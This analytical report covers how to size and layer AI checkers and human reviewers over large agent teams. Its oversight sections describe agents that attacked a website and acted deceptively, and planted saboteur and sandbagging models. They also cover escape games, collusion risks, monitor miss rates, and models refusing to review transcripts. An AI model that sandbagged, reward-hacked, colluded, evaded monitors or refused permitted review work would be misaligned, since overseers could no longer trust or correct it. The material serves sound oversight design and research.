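where *y* rises with the cost of an hour's delay relative to the cost of a server for an hour. Across systems from very small to extremely large, this rule gave the optimal number of servers or came within one of it. With a load of 100 in the example, 105 checkers (*y* = 0.5) would leave about half the outputs waiting, and 120 (*y* = 2) would leave only about 3%. A payment system that cannot proceed without approval might justify the extra ten checkers. An overnight review of documents probably would not.

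The square-root rule is an approximation for large systems, but *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for using it in moderate-sized ones. The assumption of random arrivals is a bigger worry, because workers often start together. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) compares simulated waits for a software team with two reviewers against a standard queueing formula. It notes that the formula treats the gaps between arrivals as independent, whereas outputs from a few developers working sequentially are correlated. The simulated waits still grew in a pattern similar to the formula's.

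Synchronised agents could cause a much worse mismatch. Suppose an orchestrator starts all 100 workers at the same moment and each takes exactly 30 minutes. At 30% coverage, 30 outputs arrive for checking together every half hour. If every check takes exactly 10 minutes, 14 checkers need three rounds, and the average wait is 6 minutes instead of 26 seconds. Staggering the workers' start times would fix this without adding checkers.

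Large pools are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated load. If checks take 12 minutes instead of the estimated 10, the load from 100 workers rises from 10 to 12, which 14 checkers can handle, but the load from 1,000 workers rises from 100 to 120, which is too much for 110 checkers. The square-root rule covers only random variation around a known average, so a designer who is unsure of the average should allow for that separately.

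### Starting checkers on demand

The staffing rule comes from workplaces that pay people while they wait for work, but software can start a checker when an output arrives. If any number of checkers can run at once, outputs don't wait and the designer doesn't have to choose the number of checkers in advance.

The load still determines the average number running and the total cost. The square root of the load now helps estimate how high the number running rises at peaks. The number usually varies randomly between about 4 and 16 with a load of 10, and between 80 and 120 with a load of 100.

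In practice, something usually limits the number of checkers, and then queues return. Companies that sell access to models often limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. In the example, a check uses 200,000 tokens over 10 minutes, or 20,000 a minute. If the limit for the checkers' model were 240,000 tokens a minute, only 12 checkers could run at once. At 30% coverage, the average wait would then be 2.2 minutes with 100 workers. With 120 workers, the load would reach 12 and the queue would keep growing. If workers and checkers share one limit, the designer should reserve part of it for checking, because 100 workers use 4 million tokens a minute and could leave too few for the checkers.

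A spending cap usually reduces coverage instead of causing a queue. Checking 30% of the work of 100 agents takes 60 checks an hour and costs $72. If the hourly budget stays the same while the workforce grows to 1,000, those 60 checks cover only 3% of the outputs. Ranking outputs by risk then matters more, though even a good ranking can't put every fault in the top 3%.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models a similar shortage of human checkers. Machines can check a share *m* of the work, and people check as much of the rest as they have time for. If machines can check 20% and people can cover half of what remains, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the amount of work then doubled while the people's capacity stayed the same, the checked share would fall to 40%. The same arithmetic applies if automatic tests can check the share *m* and a capped pool of AI checkers examines as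 much of the rest as it can.

Hardware imposes limits too. At Cursor, after the team restricted how much memory each agent used, the disk became the bottleneck. Hundreds of agents compiling code at once read and wrote many gigabytes a second, which Lin reports significantly affected the whole system's throughput. Checkers that compile code and run tests would add to that traffic and might slow the workers down, even if the provider didn't limit their model calls. Cursor later divided a browser project into many self-contained packages, which cut the time spent waiting for compilation and raised throughput several times over.

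Shared resources can also cancel the benefit of adding agents. In an early design, Cursor's agents coordinated through one file that they had to lock before changing. According to Lin, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Checkers that take turns writing to one shared list of verdicts could have the same problem.

### Three ways that checking can grow

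The load formula applies to checking individual outputs. Other kinds of oversight depend on how workers affect each other, or on the quality of the work as a whole, and they grow at different rates.

**The number of individual outputs grows in proportion to the number of workers.** With ten times as many workers, the checking load also rises tenfold if coverage and the other factors stay the same. This applies to catching faulty code and approving payments. As a software project grows, however, a checker may have to read more of it to judge one change. If the average check rose from 10 to 15 minutes as the workforce grew from 100 to 1,000, the load would rise from 10 to 150 instead of 100.

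**The number of worker pairs grows with the square of the number of workers.** *N* workers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 workers, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Checkers need to compare pairs when the danger lies in how two pieces of work combine, for example when two agents change the same function in incompatible ways, or when agents might cooperate to hide something. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. If each pair took one minute to check every hour, 1,000 workers would need 8,325 checkers.

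Most pairs of workers never interact, so a designer can avoid most of this growth. If each worker's output affects six others on average, there are only 3*N* pairs to check, or 3,000 for 1,000 workers. In Cursor's final design for its browser project, workers did not communicate with each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that had requested the task.

A team of agents can have far fewer collisions than possible pairs. In Cursor's experiments, agents rebuilt the SQLite database. With an older version of the system, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file. They could have formed 687,378 pairs, but the file had 7,771 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents make incompatible changes to the same code. The software that stores the code detects these conflicts, so nobody has to search through the pairs. In the newer version, a neutral agent resolved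 each conflict, and workers could flag oversized files for another agent to split up.

According to Lin, the newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, while the older one had more than 70,000 in the less than two hours before Cursor paused it. The older version had been saving changes about 70 times as fast, so the number of conflicts per change may have fallen much less than the total number. Some interactions leave no conflict for the software to detect. For example, three of the older version's packages dealt with SQL, the database's query language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work. A checker needs to look at the whole project instead of at pairs to find that kind of problem.

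**Estimating the overall fault rate needs a nearly fixed sample.** A team might want to know only whether quality is getting worse, or whether a new model makes more mistakes. To estimate a fault rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 outputs.

This calculation does not use the number of workers. A correction for small populations reduces the sample when it is a large part of all the work. If the agents in the example run all day, the daily samples are 234 of 480 outputs for 10 workers, 417 of 4,800 for 100 workers, and 452 of 48,000 (less than 1%) for 1,000 workers.

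The calculation assumes that the verdict on each sampled output is right. The ordinary checkers in the example catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. A team that knew these two rates could correct the estimate for those errors, but it would need a larger sample of about 1,360 outputs. A slower, more reliable check may therefore be better for the sample.

The table compares how many checkers each type of oversight requires, assuming one minute per pair per hour and one estimate of the fault rate each day.

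| Type of oversight | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 30% of outputs | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Comparing every pair of workers | 0.75 | 82.5 | 8,325 |
| Estimating the overall fault rate | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

A large workforce can therefore measure its quality with only a few checkers, but they would miss most of the faults. At 1,000 workers, the daily sample of 452 outputs would catch fewer than 1% of them. Each question about quality also needs its own sample. For example, a team that wants equally precise fault rates for ten kinds of work has to check almost ten times as many outputs.

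A growing organisation usually needs a mixture of methods. It can check a constant share of risky outputs, limit which workers affect each other, and monitor the remaining outputs with a small random sample. Each layer added to check the checkers increases the total workload.

### What Cursor and Bun report

Few published accounts of large agent teams include the number of checkers. In its first account of its browser project, Cursor described hundreds of workers and a single judge. The judge ran once per cycle and did not examine each output, so its work depended on the number of cycles. Doubling the number of workers would not necessarily have doubled that work. Cursor later removed the judge because, according to Lin, the agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

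The integrator that Cursor tried and dropped had a very different load, because the work of hundreds of agents had to pass through it. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. A single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. If checking each commit carefully took one minute, the load would have been about 17, and the square-root rule would have given 21 integrators. But the integrator also had to combine changes, possibly in order, so adding integrators might not have removed the whole delay.

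Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under that rule, one small error could halt the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule the error rate stayed small and roughly constant, though he gives no figure. He suggests that an agent could regularly take a copy of the code and fix the remaining errors before a release. The final design he describes has planners and workers but no dedicated checkers. That may be acceptable for an experimental browser that Cursor never intended anyone outside to use, but it's a poor precedent for software that handles payments.

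Cursor used reviewers in its later SQLite experiments. Lin calls their work much cheaper than the work they examined and suspects it contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, but he doesn't give the number of reviewers or test the system without them. The published token figures don't show the ratio of reviewers to workers either. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists totals from 2.6 billion to 14.7 billion tokens for different combinations of models, but divides them only between planners and workers.

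In the more precise account of Bun's conversion to Rust, Sumner required at least two reviewers for every agent that wrote code. Each reviewer saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner first tried this on three files, each with one writer, two reviewers and one agent that applied the reviewers' suggestions. He then used the same arrangement for all 1,448 files, so the planned amount of checking grew in proportion to the work.

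The clearest headcount comes from the stage when the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. Sixty-four Claude instances worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one instance fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the reviewers' suggestions. That made 32 checkers and 32 workers, or one checker per worker. If only the agents that wrote the original fixes count as workers, there were two checkers per worker.

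Neither figure shows how busy the reviewers were. A reviewer can't start until there is something to review. If a fix took 20 minutes, each review 5 minutes, and the final changes another 5, the two reviewers would do 10 minutes of work for every 25 minutes of other work, a ratio of 0.4. Sumner says the whole project cost about $165,000 over 11 days, or roughly $25 per commit, but he does not break down the cost by role.

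The load formula can also be solved for review time to check a published account. In the project's busiest hour, on the day of the compiler fixes, the agents made 695 commits. If each commit had received two reviews, shared among 32 reviewers, a review could have lasted at most 83 seconds on average. Either the reviews were very short or one review covered several commits. The second seems more likely, because Sumner describes reviewers examining all the changes to a package together.

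The Bun project did not compare two reviewers with one or three, so its success doesn't show that two was the right number. An existing test suite with over a million assertions also checked the finished code. A team might need more from its reviewers if it lacks such a suite, or less if its work is simpler.

### Why copying another organisation's ratio misleads

Software companies have argued for decades about the right number of human testers per developer. According to Iberle and Bartlett's *Estimating Tester to Developer Ratios (or Not)*, that number depends on factors including how many defects developers introduce, how many they remove before testing, how quickly testers work, how much a missed defect matters, and how much time testers spend on other jobs. A fixed ratio would be right only if all of these stayed the same or changes in them cancelled out.

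The examples come from real projects under changed names. An online shop built by experienced developers had one tester for every four developers, while a smaller, simpler shop had one tester for its only developer. That developer was inexperienced, had no specifications and did little testing before handover, and the tester also had to document the product.

Iberle and Bartlett then estimated how many testers a third project with eight developers would need. The first shop's ratio gave two testers and the second's gave eight. After comparing the conditions on the three projects, they narrowed the range to four to six. The project used about four. Iberle and Bartlett put the margin of error at around 25% to 50%, even when an organisation uses its own figures.

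Published ratios are harder to use because organisations don't agree on who counts as a tester or developer. Kaner, Hendrickson and Brock (2001) write that one tester per developer has sometimes been a good ratio and sometimes a poor one. Microsoft's *Test to Developer ratios* compares a project of 20 developers and 2 testers with one of 11 each, and concludes that you can't tell from the numbers alone which will make the better product. The outcome depends mostly on what the developers themselves do about quality.

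The same ratio of checkers to workers can also describe very different amounts of checking. In the numerical example, checking every output takes a third of a checker per worker. Another team, whose workers each finish 20 small outputs an hour and whose checkers take 10 minutes to examine one, would need the same ratio to check only a tenth of its outputs.

Copying Bun's ratio of two checkers per worker would lead to the opposite error of having too many checkers. The 100 workers in the example would have 200 checkers, but reviewing every output twice would keep only 67 of them busy.

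Adding checkers can also change how the workers behave. Iberle and Bartlett describe a case in which developers who knew more testers had joined began to skip their own tests, so more defects reached the testers. A few reliable products succeeded with at most one tester for every ten developers, because the developers took unusual care to prevent defects. An AI worker is unlikely to react to checkers that its instructions never mention, but a designer could cause the same problem by removing the workers' own tests to save money once the checkers are in place.

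Two teams of the same size can perform differently. Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure varied by task and improved results by up to 13 percentage points.

Iberle and Bartlett recommend ratios only for early estimates, when the number of developers is known but the work is still vague. Once a manager knows the work in detail, Iberle and Bartlett prefer to list the testing tasks and estimate the time for each. The designer of a team of AI agents can get this detail quickly by running a short trial to measure the output rate and how long a check takes. The designer can then put those figures into the load formula instead of borrowing a ratio.

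## Checking the checkers and arranging them in layers

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows each checker's catch rate. In practice somebody has to measure it, and if other agents measure it, someone has to check those agents too. A large team can therefore end up with several layers of agents, each overseeing the one below.

### Measuring a checker with seeded faults

A checker's records don't show what it missed. In the numerical example, full checking passes about 182 outputs an hour, including 2 faulty ones that look just like the rest. One way to find the miss rate is to plant known errors, called seeded faults, in copies of the work and count how many the checker misses.

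If a checker misses a share *m* of faults, it catches all of *n* seeded faults with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives roughly 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score. The exact bounds are:

| Seeded faults, all caught | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A checker that catches ten out of ten faults could therefore still miss a quarter of all faults. The *Auditing games for sandbagging* paper describes a test with ten specially prepared models and one team of auditors, and acknowledges that this sample was too small to estimate a detection rate.

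If a checker catches 80 out of 100 seeded faults, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Narrowing that range to about 4 points either way takes around 400 faults, which would cost $480 to check in the example. The test also needs outputs known to be sound, because a checker that rejected everything would catch every seeded fault.

AI checkers are easier to retest than people. As *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer. A new instance of an AI checker has no memory of the last test, so a designer can use the same faults again. Running 10 faults 30 times each shows how consistently the checker handles those 10, but it gives little evidence about other faults, so it isn't equivalent to testing 300 different ones.

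### Why easy test cases overstate quality

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the seeded faults are representative of the real ones. Suppose half of real faults are easy to recognise and half are hard, and a checker catches 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. If 90% of the seeded faults are easy, the checker will score about 94% on them, and adding more faults in the same proportions will only make the wrong figure look more certain.

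Planted faults tend to be easy to spot because whoever plants them needs to be sure that they are faults. A deleted line or an impossible date is quick to produce and to notice. Real faults that earlier checks missed make better tests. For example, a designer could take a programming error that a customer found months later and put it back into the old code. The test cases should also look like ordinary work, because leading models can often tell when someone is testing them. If a designer changes a checker's instructions after seeing which faults it missed, the next test needs new faults.

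An Anthropic test shows how hard realistic cases can be. The company planted three saboteur models for an audit to find, and the automated auditor alone exposed only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts the auditor had scored as most concerning. Three cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the auditor was evidently more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for judging the models.

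### Checking a sample again

In a repeat check, a second checker examines a random sample of the work the first one approved, so no artificial faults are needed. Finding misses this way is expensive because most approved work is sound. In the example, a second checker that has the same catch rate, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would need about 114 checks, costing $137, to find one missed fault.

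If both checkers examine the same outputs separately, the team can estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between their findings. Suppose each catches 8 faults, with an average of 6.4 in common. The estimated total is 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10, so each has a catch rate of 80%. This works only if the checkers err independently. With the 10% shared blind spot from the earlier example, the overlap rises to 7.1 and the estimated total falls to 9. The team would then believe that each checker caught 89% of faults.

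A repeat check is more convincing if it uses different evidence. Cilliers (2014) describes a programme in which head teachers or parents reported whether teachers were at school. Independent surprise visits showed that teachers were present 14 percentage points less often than reported. Comparing one report with another might not have revealed this, because every type of monitor understated absence.

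### A large audit by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked the website Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

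The researchers couldn't read all this, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. The resulting analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and was also hard to check.

The analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers sometimes took a while to notice such mistakes. According to METR, the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the concern.

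Some of the researchers' checks were more like a test with known answers. They obtained the exact times of 20 actions and used them to validate a method for reconstructing the times of the rest. They also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

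METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Using AI agents was therefore the only practical way to do the audit, but this is not evidence that AI auditors can work unsupervised.

### Testing auditors on labelled cases

METR gives examples of its agents' errors but no error rate. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well AI auditors did on an earlier set of transcripts, which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. They reran METR's original test with two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

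The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Researchers had planted most of the sandbagging, typically by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its recorded reasoning. Unprompted sandbagging might be easier or harder to detect.

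Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with different instructions, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A designer who tests checkers should count refusals separately, because a refusal leaves the output unchecked.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor with these rates catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 others. Someone then has to review the 575 flagged transcripts, and 20 cases of sandbagging remain undetected.

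The effect of an error in the false alarm rate depends on how common the behaviour is. A team that knows the two rates can subtract the expected false alarms and recover the true figure of 1%. But if the false alarm rate is really 6% and the team believes it is 5%, the estimate is 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. If the behaviour occurs in 20% of transcripts, the same mistake gives an estimate of 21%. For rare misbehaviour, the team has to measure the false alarm rate very precisely before it can trust the estimate.

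### How many overseers a layered team needs

Suppose one overseer can supervise ten agents. Then 1,000 agents need 100 overseers, those 100 need 10 more, and those 10 need one, for a total of 111 overseers. The last column of the table assumes that each layer preserves 90% of the relevant information it receives.

| Workers | Layers of overseers | Overseers | Overseers per 100 workers | Information reaching the top |
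|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 111 | 11.1 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,111 | 11.1 | 66% |

The overhead stays near 11% because each layer is a tenth the size of the one below. In general, if each overseer supervises *s* agents, there are about 1/(*s* − 1) overseers per worker. The number of layers grows by only one for each tenfold increase in the workforce.

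Calculating from the checking load gives the same total, 111 checkers. Checking 30% of the outputs of 1,000 workers keeps 100 checkers busy. A second layer that re-examines 10% of those checks needs 10 more, if each re-examination takes as long as the original check. A third layer that re-examines 10% of the second layer's work needs one more.

These upper layers catch very few faults. Suppose the first layer examines 600 outputs an hour, of which 30 are faulty, and misses 6. If the second layer picks 60 of the 600 at random, it will get 0.6 of those missed faults an hour and catch about half a fault, which raises the combined catch rate only from 80% to 81.6%. The second layer is more useful for measuring the first. In a day it re-examines 1,440 checks and finds about a dozen misses, which may have a common cause that the designer can fix.

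Upper layers can catch more if the lower ones send them difficult cases. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a healthcare system that assigns tasks by complexity to three tiers modelled on a nurse, a physician and a specialist. Much of the benefit still came from the lower tiers. They absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing them harmed safety more than any other change the researchers tested.

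### What gets lost between layers

The 90% figure in the table is an assumption, but economists have long used this kind of compounding to explain why companies don't grow forever. Williamson (1967) called the problem "control loss" in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length and sets out his model.

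Williamson drew on experiments in which people passed a message or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. He argued that a hierarchy similarly distorts reports on their way up and instructions on their way down. Managers also have limited capacity, so one who is already fully occupied can take on more subordinates only by knowing less about each one.

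Williamson defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. With *k* layers above the workers, α^*k* of the top manager's intentions survive. The net value per worker is roughly

v × α^k − c × s/(s − β),

where *v* is the value of a worker's output under perfect control, after other costs, *c* is the cost of a worker, *s* is the number of subordinates per manager, and β is the pay at one level divided by the pay at the level below. Extra layers allow more workers but reduce what each one contributes.

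Suppose *v* is twice *c*, each overseer supervises ten agents, and overseers cost the same as workers (β = 1). If α is 90%, total net value is highest with five layers and 100,000 workers, and a sixth layer would turn it into a loss. If α is 80%, two layers and 100 workers are best. With these invented numbers, a modest change in how well each layer communicates changes the best number of workers by a factor of 1,000.

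A designer can reduce the number of layers by giving each overseer more agents, but each agent then gets less attention. With only five agents per overseer, 1,000 workers need 251 overseers in five layers. Each of those layers would have to preserve about 94% of the information to match three layers that each preserve 90%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same formula to chains of AI agents that delegate to one another. If each hand-over loses 3% of the user's intent, five hand-overs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The book recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. This limits the harm a misunderstanding can do, but it doesn't restore the lost intent.

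Williamson assumed that information lost at one level stays lost, which fits AI agents poorly because software can attach the original request and output, unchanged, to every report. An overseer at the top can also bypass the layers between by drawing its own random sample of the workers' outputs. The capacity limit fits better, because no overseer can read everything below it and so has to rely on summaries. The METR researchers' thousand pages suggest that this can be difficult even with one layer of people above the agents.

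van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that control can also collapse over time. In their simulation, a manager with slightly wrong information asks worse questions, gets worse answers, and so becomes still less well informed. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions. But it never collapsed in an earlier version of the model. That happened only after they assumed that distortion gets disproportionately worse as information deteriorates. Agents that regularly return to the original records should be less vulnerable to this spiral.

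Experiments with AI teams have not settled whether hierarchy helps. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence contradictory. In one earlier study, flat teams did better on four sets of common-sense and social reasoning tasks. In another, a layered system did better on reading comprehension and on questions that require several facts.

### Supervising and motivating the monitors

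Williamson's control loss occurs even if everyone tries their best. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) studied employees who work less when nobody is watching. They found that the result depends on whether employees know when their supervisor is monitoring them.

If employees know when they are being watched, they can work only at those times. A supervisor who watches half the time then gets about half the effort, and because supervisors are employees too, the loss can compound from layer to layer and limit the size of the firm. If employees can't tell when they are being watched, the risk of a check can keep them working all the time. Calvo and Wellisz conclude that in this case the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute this and cite a later paper that they say refutes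 it mathematically.

AI agents don't save effort to enjoy leisure, so the model's account of motivation fits them only loosely. The model still adds to the earlier case for keeping some checks random, but random checks can't remove the loss Williamson describes, which comes from honest misunderstandings.

Neither theory explains why the monitor should do its job. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a solution that closely resembles seeded faults. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. He has no reason to count if she pays him the same whatever he reports, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has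 to count to know which report will earn his pay.

Rahman also shows how large the payments must be. Suppose counting costs Bob effort worth $1, and Ann takes money on 10% of nights. Bob gets $1.11 for correctly reporting no mismatch and $10 for correctly reporting one. If he counts, he earns an average of $2 a night, or $1 after the cost of his effort. If he always reports no mismatch, he also averages $1, with no effort. Slightly larger payments would therefore make counting the better choice. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, the payment for correctly reporting a mismatch would have to be $100.

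Airports use the same idea when they add images of bombs to the screens of baggage inspectors. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, people who judge the quality of images occasionally get one whose quality is already known.

AI checkers aren't paid, but developers choose and train them by score, so the scoring rule matters in much the same way. In the numerical example, a checker that approves everything gives the right verdict on 95% of outputs. If the score instead weights each kind of case by the inverse of its frequency, as Rahman's payments do, a checker that approves everything or rejects everything gets half the score of a perfect checker. This part of the theory transfers well to AI, as long as the checker can't tell which cases are tests. Like any arrangement in which agents check other agents, it also assumes that the checker and the worker don't collude.

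### Chains of overseers and capability gaps

The layers described so far could all use the same model. A harder problem is how a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in the contest is *D* points lower, its chance of winning is

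1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The chance of winning is 50% at equal ratings and about 9% at a deficit of 400 points. A model's rating in a particular contest can differ from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. They ran four games between models and fitted a line showing how performance in each role rose with general ability.

They then estimated how likely a chain of overseers would be to succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps, when the strongest model is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer.

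| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

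More steps don't always help, because each step covers a smaller gap but there are more chances to fail. The next table applies the formulas of Engels and colleagues to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that contest ratings rise point for point with general ability. In the second column, an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the third, the rules of the contest give the overseer a 400-point advantage.

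| Steps | Evenly matched | Overseer favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the task is easier for the overseer than for its opponent, and even then extra steps soon become harmful. This suggests that a designer should try to make the check easier before adding overseers, for instance by requiring evidence that a weaker model can verify.

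Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also note that real steps might depend on one another, which could make errors compound or cancel out. Some of the games were also simplified. For example, the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

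The more recent *FormalJudge* (2026) supports the idea that the type of check matters. It tested all 16 pairings of judge and potentially deceptive agent across four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. For each size of agent, the judges saw 200 deceptive runs and 200 honest ones. Ordinary language model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and reasoning step by step did not consistently help. A method that used formal verification, in which a program checks logical conditions, kept its accuracy above 90% for every size of agent.

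A stronger model may not fix a checker that performs badly. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine language models scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best score possible with the information they had. A 20-line program reached that score. The more capable models did not do detectably better than the others, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large difference. When the researchers told the models what to compare, the models scored almost 100%. Before paying for a larger model or another layer, a designer should retest the checker on the seeded faults with clearer instructions.

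## Fitting human reviewers above the checking agents

A worker can redo most flagged outputs without help, but designers often want a person to review some or all of the flags. The checking-load formula gives the number of people needed, with flags in place of outputs. It is less reliable for people than for software because people tire, forget and work limited hours.

### How many people the flags keep busy

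Suppose a person reviews every flag in the numerical example. With 30% coverage, ranked by risk, the 100 workers generate 7.5 flags an hour, of which 4.8 are real faults and 2.7 are false alarms. At 10 minutes each, the flags create 75 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 1.25 reviewers busy. A workforce of 1,000 would keep 12.5 busy. With the slack that the square-root rule recommends, 100 workers need 3 people on duty and 1,000 need about 16.

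Agents can run all 168 hours of the week, and keeping one reviewer on duty throughout takes more than four people working 40 hours each. If reviewers work only eight hours a day, 120 flags build up in the other 16 hours, and clearing them takes 20 hours of reviewing. That delay may be acceptable for draft documents, but not for a payment awaiting approval.

If a human reviewer costs $60 an hour, reviewing the flags costs $75 an hour, slightly more than the $72 that the AI checks cost.

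The table shows several ways to reduce the load. The last column gives how many real faults the system still stops per hour, assuming that people correctly judge everything they examine.

| Change | Cases for people per hour | Reviewers busy, 100 workers | Reviewers busy, 1,000 workers | Faults stopped per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| False alarm rate of 1%, not 5% | 5.3 | 0.89 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
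| The same, but catch rate falls to 60% | 4.1 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| People examine one flag in each group of three | 2.5 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| A second checker filters the flags | 5.1 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

A lower false alarm rate is the safest of these, but even a checker with no false alarms would keep 0.8 reviewers busy with real faults. Designers often reduce false alarms by telling a checker to flag only what it is sure about, but it may then miss more faults. The third row has a lower load than the second only because the checker finds 1.2 fewer faults an hour. This would look like an improvement if only the reviewers' workload were tracked.

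Grouping flags works well when they have a common cause, such as one misunderstood instruction, because a person can examine one case and apply the verdict to the rest. It can also hide a real fault among false alarms that look similar. If the groups were no better than random, a person who judged all three flags in a group by one of them would release about a quarter of the real faults.

The second checker in the last row confirms 90% of the real faults and 30% of the false alarms. It saves almost a third of the reviewers' time, but about once every two hours it lets through a fault that the first checker had caught. Nobody will learn of these faults unless people also examine some of the flags it dismissed.

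### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers studied this limit before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without a person's attention. They also measure its attention demand, meaning how much of the user's attention goes into instructing it. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out. If a robot stops while it has the person's attention, a simple estimate is

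fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

One person can manage five robots (a fan-out of 5) if each runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, because four can run while the person attends to the fifth.

Without checkers, each worker in the example runs for 30 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, so one person can supervise 4 workers. With checkers, each worker needs a person only about once every 13 hours, so the estimate rises to about 80 workers. But the workers still make 10 faults an hour and the checkers flag only 4.8 of them, so this estimate doesn't show that one person can make sure 80 workers do sound work.

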